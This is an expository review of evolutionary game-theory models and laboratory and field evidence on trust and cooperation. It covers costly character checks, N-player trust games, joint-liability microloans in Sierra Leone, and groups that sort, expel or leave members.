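In Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma, for example, cheating a cooperator earns 5 points instead of the 3 from cooperating, a gain of 2. If deceptive skill uses up 0.6 points and works a quarter of the time, it takes 2.4 points per successful deception. That is more than the gain, so cooperation is stable. If it works half the time, it takes only 1.2 points per success, and cooperation is not stable. Universal defection isn't stable either, because newcomers who recognise each other can cooperate among themselves. This last result relies on the assumption that equally clever people read each other perfectly, which may be too optimistic.

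Frank's argument therefore depends on how often people recognise an honest stranger and how hard it is to fake honesty, and none of these models measures either quantity. For example, a blush is good evidence of a conscience only if people can't easily suppress it.

### Gossip and overpaying

The cost of checking a trader's character may depend on the mix of types. Güth, Kliemt and Napel (2006), in *Population-Dependent Costs of Detecting Trustworthiness*, point out that people talk about whatever is rare. A few crooks in an honest town, or a few honest traders in a crooked one, soon become well known and so are cheaper or easier to detect. When both types are common, detection is harder and may cost too much.

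Gossip of this kind can create a second tipping point. Suppose a check costs 0.05 if either type makes up less than a fifth of the population and 0.25 otherwise. If 81 percent of people are honest, checks are cheap, the honest share rises to 87.5 percent, and average earnings end up at 0.75. If 79 percent are honest, checks are too expensive, so people trust blindly and opportunists multiply until the honest share is down to half. Trust then ends, and average earnings end up at 0.4. In a town of 1,000 with 875 honest people, trust would now collapse if 376 of them left, whereas 858 would have to leave if checks always cost 0.05. In a mostly dishonest town, gossip allows the honest share to grow from an eighth to a fifth, where it stops because honest people are no longer rare enough to be talked about.

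Honest people may also spend too much on checks. Harris (2018), in *Preferences and Cooperation*, studies people who enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake and can pay to learn whether a partner in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma feels the same. Because they value cooperation above its material benefit, they will pay more for information than it earns them. If cooperation brings only a modest material gain, or the taste for it is very strong, this overspending prevents them from spreading when they are rare, however cheap the checks are. Higher costs can help them, because they then check only once they are common enough for checks to be useful.

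Harris also finds that people find it worthwhile to check each other's character only when the mix of honest and opportunistic traders is intermediate, and suggests that one way to check is to deal only with people of a similar class, religion or language, whose character is easier to judge. If so, societies with a middling level of cooperation should be more divided into such groups than societies with very high or very low levels. Harris doesn't test this prediction.

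### People who judge others by themselves

Honest people can sometimes do well even when nobody can check anyone's character. The models above assume that everyone knows the share of honest people, but in practice people have to guess, and they tend to think others are like themselves, which psychologists call the consensus effect. Adriani and Sonderegger (2013), in *Trust, Trustworthiness and the Consensus Effect*, treat this as a reasonable inference, since a person's own character is one piece of evidence about the population that produced it. In support, they cite experiments by Engelmann and Strobel in which the effect disappeared once people learned how others in their group had behaved.

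Suppose the evidence suggests that either 30 or 70 percent of people are honest, and both are equally likely. An honest person is more likely to come from the more honest population, so she should raise her probability that 70 percent of people are honest from 0.5 to 0.7. Her chance of meeting an honest partner is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent. An opportunist who reasons the same way arrives at 42 percent. Since the threshold for trusting is 50 percent, the honest person trusts and the opportunist refuses.

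If the true share is 70 percent, the opportunists miss good deals. Averaged over both roles, they earn 0.61 and honest people earn 0.62, so honesty spreads. If the true share is 30 percent, honest people lose too much by trusting and earn 0.38, while opportunists earn 0.49. In this example, honest people earn more only if they make up more than two thirds of the population. Adriani and Sonderegger (2009), in *Trust, Introspection, and Market Participation*, likewise conclude that honest people spread only after they reach a critical mass.

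Honest people lose this advantage as they become more common, because the evidence improves and even opportunists begin to trust. Opportunists then get the same good deals and also profit from cheating, so the population can settle at a mix of the two types. A population made up entirely of opportunists is also stable. Adriani and Sonderegger cite experimental evidence from Butler, Giuliano and Guiso that fits the mechanism. Trustworthy people trusted more and were cheated more, but also took fuller advantage of profitable opportunities.

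Better law enforcement can weaken honesty in this model. In the example where the true share of honest people is 70 percent, suppose courts prevent cheating in a fifth of all dealings. Opportunists now think that 54 percent of partners will honour their trust, because some will have no choice, and so they start trusting. Everyone is better off at first. But opportunists, who had been losing out by not trusting, now earn 0.78 while honest people earn 0.70, so the honest share begins to fall. Adriani and Sonderegger find that stricter enforcement can also help honesty spread, so the model does not support a general case against courts.

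### Online reputation as a checking service

Websites where strangers trade can make it easy for everyone to check a trader's character. Güth and Kliemt see eBay's ratings as an example. They think the company was lucky to start with enough honest users to avoid the trap, perhaps because its first users already felt part of a community. By 2004 many buyers took few precautions, which Güth and Kliemt saw as a sign that buyers believed the honest share was too high for checking to be worthwhile. In the model, the honest share falls when it is that high.

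They also worried about the quality of the ratings. A seller with a bad record could open a new account or buy someone else's good one. He could also earn good ratings in many small sales and then cheat on a large one.

Güth and Kliemt compare eBay with an imaginary service that verifies identities, charges for information and lowers the rating of anyone who fails to report on a deal. In a 1996 simulation, the service could only compare the two parties' reports, but honest traders still drove out the others if they started as more than half the population. The computers of the time were too slow to test whether this lasted. Güth and Kliemt predicted that eBay would have to become harder to cheat, and that large deals would still need guarantees.

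Whether trust encourages honesty also depends on how visible past conduct is. In the model in *Trust and Trustworthiness in an Economy with Heterogeneous Individuals* (Katuščák and Slemrod, 2006), a partnership can continue as long as both sides behave well, while a cheat must look for a new partner each time. If new partners can't see his record, he quickly finds another victim in a trusting society, so more trust generally leads to less honesty. If they can see it, trust benefits only people with a clean record, and more trust leads to more honesty. Where records are hard to see, people judge strangers by the reputation of the whole group. Each cheat damages that reputation but bears little of the harm himself, so there is too little honesty. However, *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) shows that strangers can sustain cooperation even when they see only a few of each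 other's past actions.

Someone still has to verify the records. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) note that telling real reviews from fake ones takes time, and that language models may make this harder by producing plausible fakes. They study repeated games in which players must pay to find out what their partner did. Tit for tat checks in every round. A more trusting strategy checks until the partner has proved cooperative, and after that only in a quarter of the rounds. In their simulated prisoner's dilemma, this trusting strategy was the most successful at intermediate checking costs, but constant defectors were the most common type when costs were high. The strategy did reasonably well even against players who cooperated only until the checking lapsed, much like eBay sellers who trade honestly while preparing a large fraud.

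In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to AI users and developers. Users can check whether a system is safe, and developers can save money by making it unsafe. Safe, widely used systems prevail only if the penalty for an unsafe system exceeds the extra cost of a safe one and checking is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. Otherwise, developers end up making unsafe systems, which people either use anyway or avoid.

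Most of these models match people at random, so a truster who discovers an opportunist loses her chance to trade. Güth and colleagues acknowledge that real people can look for someone else. If a truster in the example could keep checking new partners at 0.1 each until she found an honest one, checking would be better than blind trust until about 85 percent of partners were honest, rather than 75 percent. But if only a quarter were honest, she would need to check four people on average, and the total cost of 0.4 would equal her entire gain from the trade. Choosing partners therefore reduces the number of opportunists in a trusting population, but the trap still begins at an honest share of 25 percent.

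## Group loans in Sierra Leone and the trust game

The trust games so far have had two players, but people often trust a whole group. Savers give money to several fund managers, and some banks lend to groups whose members are liable for each other's debts. *The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics* (Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki, 2016) extended the trust game to many players. Later models added chance, networks and punishment, and a recent one was designed to match the repayment record of real borrowers.

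### Why investors disappear

Everyone in this game is an investor, a trustworthy trustee or an untrustworthy trustee. Each investor pays one unit into a fund, which the trustees divide equally. A trustworthy trustee turns each unit she receives into R₁ units for the investors and another R₁ for herself. An untrustworthy trustee turns each unit into R₂ units for himself and returns nothing. R₂ is larger than R₁ but smaller than 2R₁, so an untrustworthy trustee earns more from each unit than a trustworthy one, but the group as a whole earns less.

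Let q be the share of trustees who are trustworthy, and m the number of investors per trustee. An investor earns R₁q − 1, a trustworthy trustee earns R₁m, and an untrustworthy one earns R₂m. The table shows how the population changes under the replicator equation with R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 3, starting from 60 percent investors, 36 percent trustworthy trustees and 4 percent untrustworthy ones.

| Trustworthy share of trustees | Investors' share of the population | Investor earns | Trustworthy trustee earns | Untrustworthy trustee earns |
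|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 70% | 23% | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 8% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 40% | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

At first there are so few trustees per investor that both kinds of trustee earn more than investors do, and many investors become trustees. Untrustworthy trustees always earn 50 percent more than trustworthy ones, so the trustworthy share of trustees, q, falls for as long as anyone invests. Once q is below one half, or 1/R₁ in general, investing loses money and investors can only become rarer. As they disappear, the trustees have less to divide, and the difference in earnings between the two kinds shrinks to zero. Selection then stops, with 40 percent of trustees still trustworthy but no investors left.

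Abbass and colleagues find that investors die out whenever the population starts with even a few untrustworthy trustees. Without untrustworthy trustees, the population in the example would settle at one third investors and two thirds trustworthy trustees. That mix is still far from the best outcome. In a population of 300, it produces 300 units of wealth, whereas 299 investors and one trustworthy trustee would produce 897.

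Wang (2023) points out in *Evolution of trust in structured populations* that investors in this game can't decline to invest. An investor who loses faith in trustees can only respond by becoming one, as if a bank became a borrower after too many defaults. Many later models therefore fix the roles and let people copy only others in the same role.

### Chance, networks and fines

The replicator equation describes very large populations, in which luck averages out. Lim (2020), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters*, calculated what happens with 50 investors and 50 trustees. Each investor chooses how much to invest, the money triples, and the trustee chooses how much to return. People usually copy someone successful on their own side and very occasionally try something new. If earnings influence copying equally on both sides, trustees return nothing in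 the most common state. But if earnings influence copying much more among investors than among trustees, then in the most common state investors invest everything and trustees return nearly all of it.

This is probably because the trustees' honesty then drifts largely by chance, while investors respond to it quickly. An investor gains 2 by trusting a fully honest trustee and loses only 1 by trusting a complete cheat, so investors give up trust less readily than suspicion. The investors might be like a bank that watches its returns closely, and the trustees like borrowers who repay mostly out of habit. Lim finds that trust also rises when trustees are far fewer than investors, since chance matters more in a small population. In both cases the population keeps moving between states, so average trust is only moderate.

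Networks can help or harm investors. Wang analysed a two-player version of the game in which earnings influence copying only slightly, and found that investors die out on a network too and have a harder time returning. With R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 3, a few new investors among randomly mixed trustees can spread if more than half the trustees are trustworthy. If everyone has four fixed neighbours and compares earnings with one of them at a time, the requirement is 86 percent by Wang's formula, presumably because an investor then competes with the neighbours who have just taken her money.

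When people respond strongly to earnings, trust can survive on a grid only if trustees return a moderate share. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games*. Each investor in their simulations has four trustees as neighbours, and the money she gives each one triples. If honest trustees return more than four ninths of the tripled money, she still profits when one of the four cheats, so she keeps investing. The cheat earns more than the honest trustees around him, so others copy him, and eventually all four neighbours cheat her. If honest trustees return between a third and four ninths, a single cheat makes investing unprofitable, so she stops, and he loses his income before many people copy him.

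*A Networked N-Player Trust Game and Its Evolutionary Dynamics* (2018) reports that dense, even networks of players support more trust when the temptation to cheat is low or cheats are very rare at the start. Under harder conditions, sparse networks in which some people have many more links than others support more trust.

Investors could also reward honest trustees. Zhang and colleagues find that moderate rewards can support trust on a grid, while excessive ones eventually undermine it. In a randomly mixing population, rewards don't prevent trust from collapsing, since an investor who leaves the reward to others never does worse than one who pays it. An institution can avoid this problem by collecting the money and paying the rewards itself. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (2023) shows that incentives paid to trustees in this way can be enough to sustain trust.

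When investors can punish cheats, a population may end up honest or dishonest depending on its starting mix of strategies. In *Evolution of trust in a hierarchical population with punishing investors*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2022) let some investors spend a fraction λ of their investment on fining cheats, and the same again on fining investors who don't punish. Suppose people meet in groups of ten, one person in ten is an investor, and cheating earns 5 percent more than honesty. If λ is below about 1.2 percent, cheats take over from any starting mix. If it is between 1.2 and 10 percent, then depending on the starting mix, either all investors come to punish and all trustees become honest, or punishment dies out and all trustees cheat. Higher fines can widen the range of starting mixes that lead to honesty. Investors in this model never stop investing, so in its low-trust state trustees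 exploit them permanently, whereas a real lender would presumably stop lending.

### Loans that depend on the whole group

In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) followed 7,108 borrowers from a microfinance lender in Sierra Leone, in 1,589 groups, for up to five years. Groups typically had five members, who chose each other but could not be close relatives. Each member received an equal share of the loan, and her monthly repayment was about a quarter of her expected profit. If the group did not repay in full, every member lost access to future loans, which is a stronger penalty than a small fine. Those loans grew larger with each renewal. The lender kept no record of who in a group had paid.

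In *Banking on cooperation*, Gehrig, Mesoudi and Lamba describe such joint liability as a cooperation dilemma. A member gains by paying as little as possible while the others pay enough to keep the loans coming. But if nobody else pays, her own payment is wasted. Both full repayment and no repayment can therefore be stable.

Liu (2026), in *An Evolutionary Computation Approach to Field-Calibrated N-Player Trust Games for Counterfactual Analysis*, fitted a many-player trust game to data from 1,589 borrowing groups in Sierra Leone, almost certainly the same ones. The model has a finite population of borrowers who gradually adapt their strategies. Liu chose its parameters to reproduce a single figure, the average on-time repayment rate of 90.4 percent in later loans. The experiments that followed used five different sets of parameters.

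In one experiment, borrowers owed 1.12 for every 1 they borrowed. When Liu made loan renewal 15 percent less valuable to them, the share of banks that lent fell from 64 to 92 percent, depending on the parameters, down to 10 to 48 percent.

A much simpler calculation than Liu's suggests how a modest cut could do so much damage. Suppose each of five members either pays 1.12 or pays nothing, and nobody covers for anyone else, so the group's loan is renewed only if all five pay. Renewal is worth 1.9 to each member. If nine borrowers in ten pay, the other four members all pay with probability 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, so a member who pays 1.12 can expect 1.25 in return. After a 15 percent cut, renewal is worth 1.615 and the expected return falls to 1.06, which is less than the payment. The share of borrowers who must pay for payment to be worthwhile has risen from 88 to 91 percent. A population with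 90 percent payers is now below that threshold, and each borrower who stops paying makes payment less worthwhile for the rest.

Lenders also have a thin margin. A bank that gets back either 1.12 or nothing for each 1 lent breaks even when 1/1.12, or 89.3 percent, of its loans are repaid. The observed rate of 90.4 percent is only 1.1 percentage points higher. Real lenders recover some money late or in part, so their margin is probably wider, but a small fall in repayment could still make lending unprofitable at this interest rate.

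### Paying other people's debts

The Sierra Leone lender's policy manual requires members to pay immediately for anyone who is late. Sabin and colleagues report that members did cover for each other, and also shamed and ostracised people who didn't pay. Liu compared several rules for how much of their business surplus trustworthy borrowers put towards other members' debts. Using up to a quarter of it slightly raised the model's high-trust result, from 99.0 percent to between 99.2 and 99.8 percent.

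With all five sets of parameters, full co-repayment led to the lowest repayment in the long run but also to the fastest escape from a low-trust trap. This is probably because, when trustworthy borrowers are rare, a group can keep its loans only if its trustworthy members pay for the others, and without loans, borrowers gain nothing by being honest. Once trustworthy borrowers are common, paying for others lets free riders keep their loans. In the model by Dong and his colleagues, people who always contributed to joint projects similarly made cooperation easier to start but lowered the share of ordinary people who contributed.

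If this is right, a lender entering a distrustful area might start by requiring full co-repayment and relax the rule once most people repay. The Sierra Leone lender's written rule resembles the one that does worst in the long run. However, these comparisons come entirely from the model, which is wrong about these borrowers in at least one way.

### The wrong prediction about group size

Liu's model predicts that larger groups repay better, but in the field data they repaid worse. This result is a real test of the model and matters more than the match with 90.4 percent, because Liu chose the parameters to produce that match.

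Models of group lending often favour large groups because they spread the cost of a default. *Joint Liability Model with Adaptation to Climate Change* (2024) makes this point, and in *A Markov process model of joint liability and loan repayment* (2026) larger pools of borrowers lead to lower interest rates for the same reason. Suppose each member has a one in ten chance of failing to pay, independently of the others, and the rest are willing to pay up to a quarter more than their own share. A group of five can then cover one default, a group of ten can cover two, and a group of twenty can cover four, so the chance that the group fails falls from 8.1 percent to 7.0 percent to 4.3 percent as the group grows.

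This calculation assumes that people behave the same way in a group of any size. But a member of a larger group may find it easier to avoid paying unnoticed, or feel less pressure from people she knows less well. She may also doubt that everyone else will pay. If nobody covered for anyone in the earlier example, a group of ten would need 94 percent payers for payment to be worthwhile, compared with 88 percent in a group of five. The model may therefore overstate how readily members help each other, or leave out how group size changes their behavior. Either mistake would also affect its results on co-repayment.

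The groups in the field comparison averaged only 4.5 members, so the data provide little evidence about large groups. Borrowers also chose their own groups, and people who formed larger groups may have differed in other ways.

### Fitting a model to one average

Matching one average shows that the model can produce a realistic repayment rate, but not that it does so for the right reason. The five sets of parameters all passed the same test, yet they differ in how many banks lend even before any change. Lending falls sharply in all five, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular choice of parameters. But all five share the model's assumptions, so they would all be wrong if borrowers don't adapt the way Liu supposes.

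The average could also result from the lender excluding bad payers. Of the 1,589 groups, only 197 received a fifth loan, mostly because the lender dropped groups that paid late or incompletely. Suppose half of all groups pay on time 94 percent of the time and the other half 76 percent, for an average of 85 percent. If the lender drops three quarters of the worse groups, the average among the rest rises to 90.4 percent, though no borrower has changed. A model that explains the same figure by borrowers adapting their strategies would lead to the wrong advice about such a population. For example, it would fail to predict that the average will fall again if the lender stops excluding bad payers.

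In the monthly records, Sabin and colleagues found that repayment started high, declined during each loan, rebounded by about 4 percentage points when the group received a new loan, and then declined faster than before. Removing the worst groups did not stop the decline. In the 197 groups that received five loans, the share of each instalment paid within 30 days still fell by about 1.2 percentage points a month.

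The rebounds came after staff reminded members of their duties, although the members and rules stayed largely the same. In interviews, borrowers said they had become "relaxed" and "tired of paying". Sabin and colleagues conclude that fading motivation caused the decline, and argue against calculation, learning or lost income as the cause. If so, much of the change in these groups came from the same people behaving differently over time rather than from a successful type spreading. Reminding borrowers more often might then protect repayment just as well as a more valuable renewal would, though the effect of the reminders seemed to fade faster each time.

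A better test of Liu's model would be whether it reproduces these declines and rebounds without further fitting. Even that would leave the mix of types uncertain, because the lender recorded only what each group paid. A group in which four members cover the fifth member's share looks the same in the lender's records as one in which all five pay.

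## Laboratory groups that choose, leave or expel members

The Sierra Leone lender's records can't show how much of the repayment came from having reliable members, how much from fear of losing the loans, and how much from people repaying because those around them did. In a laboratory, experimenters can vary only how groups form and compare the results with groups formed at random.

### How much sorting cooperators need

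To measure sorting, let *a* be the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator, minus the probability that a defector meets one. If people meet at random, the two probabilities are equal and *a* is 0. If cooperators meet cooperators 70 percent of the time and defectors meet them 30 percent of the time, *a* is 0.4. If each type meets only its own, *a* is 1. The economist Ted Bergstrom uses such an index in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* to work out when cooperation can survive.

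Suppose two people meet once, and a cooperator pays c to give her partner b. She always loses c, but her chance of receiving b is higher than a defector's by a. Her advantage over a defector is therefore

ab − c,

and cooperators spread if ab > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, a must exceed one third.

This condition doesn't depend on the share of cooperators. If a is 0.4, cooperators earn 0.2 more than defectors whether a tenth of the population cooperates (0.38 against 0.18) or half does (1.1 against 0.9). Fixed sorting therefore produces no tipping point. From any starting mix, cooperators take over if a is above one third and die out if it is below, so removing some of the defectors doesn't change the eventual outcome.

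This result assumes that a cooperator gives up the same amount whoever her partner is. *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas* (Nax and Rigos, 2015) shows that some other prisoner's dilemmas do have a tipping point under fixed sorting. For example, suppose a cooperator loses 2 instead of 1 when she meets a defector, and the other payoffs stay the same. With a at 0.4, cooperators spread only if they already make up more than two thirds of the population.

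The degree of sorting can also change with the mix of cooperators and defectors. Bergstrom's earlier paper, *The Algebra of Assortativity and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2001), discusses people who choose partners by an informative but imperfect signal of their type. Suppose a test identifies each type correctly nine times in ten, and people who pass deal only with others who pass. In a population of 1,000 with ten cooperators, nine cooperators pass, but so do 99 defectors. Most people who pass are therefore defectors, and *a* is only 0.07. With 500 cooperators, 450 pass along with 50 defectors, and *a* is 0.64. With 990 cooperators, *a* falls back to 0.07, because even the people who fail are mostly cooperators.

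With b = 3 and c = 1, a exceeds one third only when 7.6 to 92.4 percent of people cooperate. Cooperators die out if they start below 7.6 percent, and if they start above it they settle at 92.4 percent of the population. Traders who could check each other's character produced the same pattern, with cooperators dying out below a threshold and reaching a stable mix with selfish people above it.

The starting mix may matter for real people too. *Cooperation in an Assortative Matching Prisoners Dilemma Experiment with Pro-Social Dummies* (2019) reports an experiment in which players met partners whose past behaviour resembled their own. Adding cooperative dummy players raised cooperation significantly above its level under random matching and under the same sorting without dummies. The paper suggests that role models in a society could similarly lift the number of cooperators past a tipping point.

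Nax and Rigos also model how sorting arises. People vote for more or less of it, depending on how well they have just done. After a defector exploits a cooperator, the cooperator wants more sorting and the defector wants less. In most of the games they study, the population ends up with either complete sorting or none. People can also create sorting by choosing their own partners. *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations* (Kun, Boza and Scheuring, 2010) models individuals who reject bad partners and look for better ones.

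### Why contributions fall in mixed groups

Most experiments on group membership use the public goods game. *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People* (Gächter and Thöni, 2005) used a version in which three people each receive 20 units and decide how many to put into a common fund. Every unit in the fund pays 0.6 to each of the three, so a contributor loses 0.4 on each unit and the other two gain 0.6 each. Each person earns 36 if all contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes, but someone who contributes nothing while the other two contribute everything earns 44.

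When people play this game repeatedly, contributions usually start at around half the maximum and then fall. A common explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as enough others do, while a sizeable minority free ride whenever it pays. Once conditional cooperators see others free riding, they contribute less. Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2019), in *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas*, surveyed 62 papers and found that cooperators react strongly to free riders however the groups were formed.

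Conditional cooperation is a lasting disposition, but it can look like selfishness or generosity depending on whether the other people in the group cooperate. Bicchieri, Duffy and Tolle simulated repeated trust games in *Trust Among Strangers*. Several conditional strategies together made up a stable majority, while unconditional cooperators survived only as a small minority. Nearly all players trusted and reciprocated, so an observer could easily have concluded that they were all following the same unconditional rule.

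A group that controls its membership may therefore contribute more because it contains different people, because its members fear exclusion, or because its conditional cooperators are responding to more cooperative groupmates. These experiments last only an hour or two, which is presumably too short for anyone's underlying disposition to change. Regrouping the same people can't raise their overall average contribution unless some of them behave differently, so a rise in that average must come from fear of exclusion or the response to groupmates. The fear should disappear in a round that everyone knows is the last, but the effect of more cooperative groupmates may persist.

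### Better company without a threat

Gächter and Thöni first had students play the public goods game once, without telling them that their choice would matter later. They then grouped the three highest contributors in each session together, the next three together, and so on. Each student learned how the groups were formed and what the other members had contributed in the first game. The new groups played ten rounds. For comparison, other students played in random groups, which Gächter and Thöni ranked afterwards by how much they had contributed.

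| Average contribution out of 20 | Sorted groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Most cooperative third | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle third | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| Least cooperative third | about 8 | about 5 |
| All groups | 13.9 | 9.5 |

The sorted groups contributed almost 50% more than the random groups, although both sets of students came from the same university and nobody could be excluded. The middle sorted groups changed most. They began by contributing as much as the middle random groups, but then their contributions rose. Gächter and Thöni suspect that these students were willing to cooperate but wary, and became more confident when they found no strong free riders in their groups.

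This effect may arise partly because students who know about the sorting expect good partners and so contribute more from the start. Rigdon, McCabe and Smith (2007), in *Sustaining Cooperation in Trust Games*, kept the sorting secret. In their trust game, both players got 20 if the first player refused to trust and 25 if the second player honoured trust. If the second player exploited it, he got 30 and the first player got 15. The first player therefore gained on average from trusting only if more than half of partners were trustworthy.

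The game lasted 20 rounds, and players were paired anew each round. In four sessions, a computer scored everyone on their recent decisions and paired the most trusting first players with the most trustworthy second players. In four others, it paired people at random. Behaviour was similar in the first five rounds, when 54 percent of first players trusted in the sorted sessions and 51 percent in the random ones. In the last five rounds, the figures were 53 percent and 27 percent.

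Second players honoured trust 84 percent of the time in those last sorted rounds and 51 percent in the random ones. This comparison exaggerates the change in their behaviour, because sorting gave trustworthy players more chances to be trusted. The difference in how much first players trusted is better evidence that people's partners affect their behaviour, since every first player made a choice in every round. The participants didn't know they could earn better partners, so they couldn't have been trying to.

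### Choosing partners and voting people out

Even selfish people have a reason to behave well when they know that others are choosing partners. In *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments*, Page, Putterman and Unel (2005) divided sessions of sixteen people into groups of four for 20 rounds. Every three rounds, participants saw each other's average contributions and could pay a small fee to rank one another as partners. A computer then grouped people who had ranked each other highly. Participants in these sessions contributed an average of 7.0 of their 10 experimental dollars, compared with 3.8 in groups that never changed.

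The first groups the computer formed contributed the most and the last contributed the least. Everyone still belonged to some group, so sorting alone could not have raised the overall average contribution. Free riders could gain by imitating cooperators until they got into a good group. Page and colleagues compared the middle rounds with the last one, when imitation no longer brought any gain, and concluded that most participants were conditional cooperators and a minority cared only about money.

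Choosing partners also left participants with more money than punishment did. Other participants stayed in fixed groups but could pay to reduce each other's earnings. They contributed 7.1 dollars, about as much as those who chose partners, but earned 12.9 dollars per round while those who chose partners earned 14.1, because punishment destroyed some of the money.

Expulsion is a harsher way to control membership. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) studied 128 students in eight groups of sixteen. Each student had 10 dollars per round, and each dollar contributed paid 20 cents to every member. Four of the groups first played 15 rounds without expulsion, and their contributions fell from 67 percent of the maximum to 8 percent.

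The same students then played another 15 rounds in which they could vote to expel members after every round except the last. If at least half the members voted against someone, that person moved permanently to a second group, whose members received only 5 dollars per round. Contributions now began at 83 percent and reached 98 percent by round 12. The other four groups could vote from the beginning and contributed 87 percent in their first round, so the improvement did not depend on first playing without expulsion.

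Removing low contributors explains little of the increase in contributions. Groups that could vote to expel members expelled fewer than three people on average. If a group of 16 contributed 20 percent on average and lost three members who gave nothing, its average would rise only to about 25 percent. Of the 52 students who played both versions and avoided expulsion, 51 contributed more when they could be expelled, and the other gave everything in both. Contributions were higher even in the first round, before anyone had been voted out, and students who received a few votes usually gave more in the next round.

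People can also choose between groups with different rules. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let participants choose, before each of 30 rounds, between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward each other and a group without such sanctions. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first, but by the end nearly everyone was in it and contributing close to the maximum. Contributions in the other group fell almost to nothing. Many people who had been free riding began to contribute as soon as they moved, so the group with sanctions grew largely by changing how newcomers behaved. Because newcomers could be punished and were also among more generous people, it is hard to say which changed their behavior.

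### Leaving bad neighbours

Cooperators who can't expel anyone may still be able to leave. In *Sustained cooperation by running away from bad behavior* (2016), Efferson, Roca and colleagues placed participants on a grid of 144 squares for 100 rounds. In each round, participants could ask to move to an empty square, then chose whether to contribute to a fund shared with anyone on the eight surrounding squares. They knew how many neighbours they had and what they had earned, but not who their neighbours were or what they would find elsewhere.

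In control sessions, the experimenters used the same pattern of occupied squares but put people on them at random in each round, so neighbourhood sizes were the same in both versions. People contributed about 41 percent of the time when they chose where to live, and roughly 23 percent when they didn't.

Cooperators moved in 32 percent of rounds and defectors in 30 percent. Cooperators tended to leave neighbourhoods where few people contributed and to stay where many did, while defectors' moves had no clear relation to how cooperative their neighbours were. In the control sessions, cooperators earned less than defectors throughout, by about a quarter of their endowment in the second half. Where people could choose, the two groups earned the same in the second half, so this much sorting would protect cooperators but not help them spread.

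Conditional cooperation also played a part. Anyone who asked to move had to say whether they would contribute if the move succeeded and if it failed. Among those who had contributed in the previous round, 78 percent planned to contribute if they moved but only 48 percent if they had to stay. Those who had just defected planned to contribute 15 percent of the time if they moved and 11 percent if they stayed. Fear of losing neighbours may also have had some effect, since a free rider whose neighbours leave has nobody to exploit.

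In *Entry or Exit?*, Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) tested the threat of leaving separately from the choice to join. Two strangers played a public goods game once, and each earned 80 points if both contributed everything or 60 if neither contributed. In one version, they could see each other's contributions and then cancel the game, which gave both of them 61 points. In another, they could take the 61 points instead of playing.

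The option to cancel raised contributions substantially. If one player contributes all 20 tokens and the other contributes nothing, the contributor gets 40 and the free rider 100, so the contributor does better by cancelling. To prevent that, even a player who cares only about money must contribute at least 11 tokens. Participants who cancelled mostly did so in response to free riding, and the others seem to have expected this.

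The option to stay out did not affect contributions. Cooperators were more optimistic about others than free riders were, as in Adriani and Sonderegger's model, but neither people's type nor their optimism affected whether they joined. Nosenzo and Tufano note that an earlier experiment by Orbell and Dawes found a benefit from optional entry, so the result may depend on details of the game.

Optional participation can also drive out moderately generous people. In one trust experiment, trustees first decided how much they would return if someone trusted them, then learned that they could leave the game for a payment equal to the truster's initial endowment. Those who had chosen to return the least or the most tended to stay, while those in between tended to leave. Presumably the selfish stayed to keep the money and the generous stayed to reward trust, while the others may have left to avoid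 the obligation.

Because the trustees had already made their decisions, the change came entirely from who stayed. Departures can change the mix of people a great deal without changing average trustworthiness. Suppose three trustees would return nothing, four would return 10 and three would return 20. If the middle four leave, the average return is still 10, but a truster now meets someone who returns either nothing or 20.

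### People left in the worst groups

In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, expelled students formed a second group and soon stopped contributing. Each dollar contributed paid 20 cents to every member, so a group needed at least six members to gain from contributions, and the second group never became that large. Its members earned far less than the other students. Even so, average earnings, including theirs, were higher in all twelve runs with expulsion than in any of the four without it.

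Some of the expelled might have done well if they had been allowed back. Most had contributed something in the round when they were voted out, just over 6 dollars on average. *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple* describes a milder system that matches people by how much they have contributed. Persistent defectors end up together, but anyone who starts contributing can move into a better group. This requires accurate information about past contributions, and the paper studies how errors undermine the system.

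The least cooperative students in Gächter and Thöni's experiment contributed more than expected once they were grouped together. They had contributed only 0.8 of 20 units on average in the first game, but contributed about 8 in their new groups. Gächter and Thöni suggest that the students saw there was nobody to exploit and that they had to cooperate to earn anything. The students may also have hoped to encourage a few conditional cooperators who had held back out of pessimism. In the final round, with nothing left to gain from encouraging others, their cooperation collapsed entirely.

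Punishment did little to raise contributions in groups of free riders. In sessions where students could fine each other, the sorted free riders used fines more than the other sorted groups but still contributed only 8.8 units, compared with 14.1 in the least cooperative third of random groups. Grouping free riders together may therefore make them harder to discipline. Rigdon and colleagues likewise found that sorting did not significantly change how often people who began by refusing or exploiting trust reached a cooperative outcome. Those who began cooperatively reached one in 62 percent of the last ten rounds when sorted, compared with 18 percent when paired at random.

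### When the rule ends

Threats of expulsion or punishment must be kept up to remain effective. In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, contributions fell sharply in the last round, when nobody could be expelled any more. The researchers argue that students who had contributed under threat never learned whether they could trust each other without it. When four of the groups began a second series with the vote restored, contributions immediately returned to 95 percent. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* reports a variant in which participants could vote to expel only once, after the fifth of 15 rounds. Some also expected a vote on punishment after the tenth round, and this raised their contributions before that vote.

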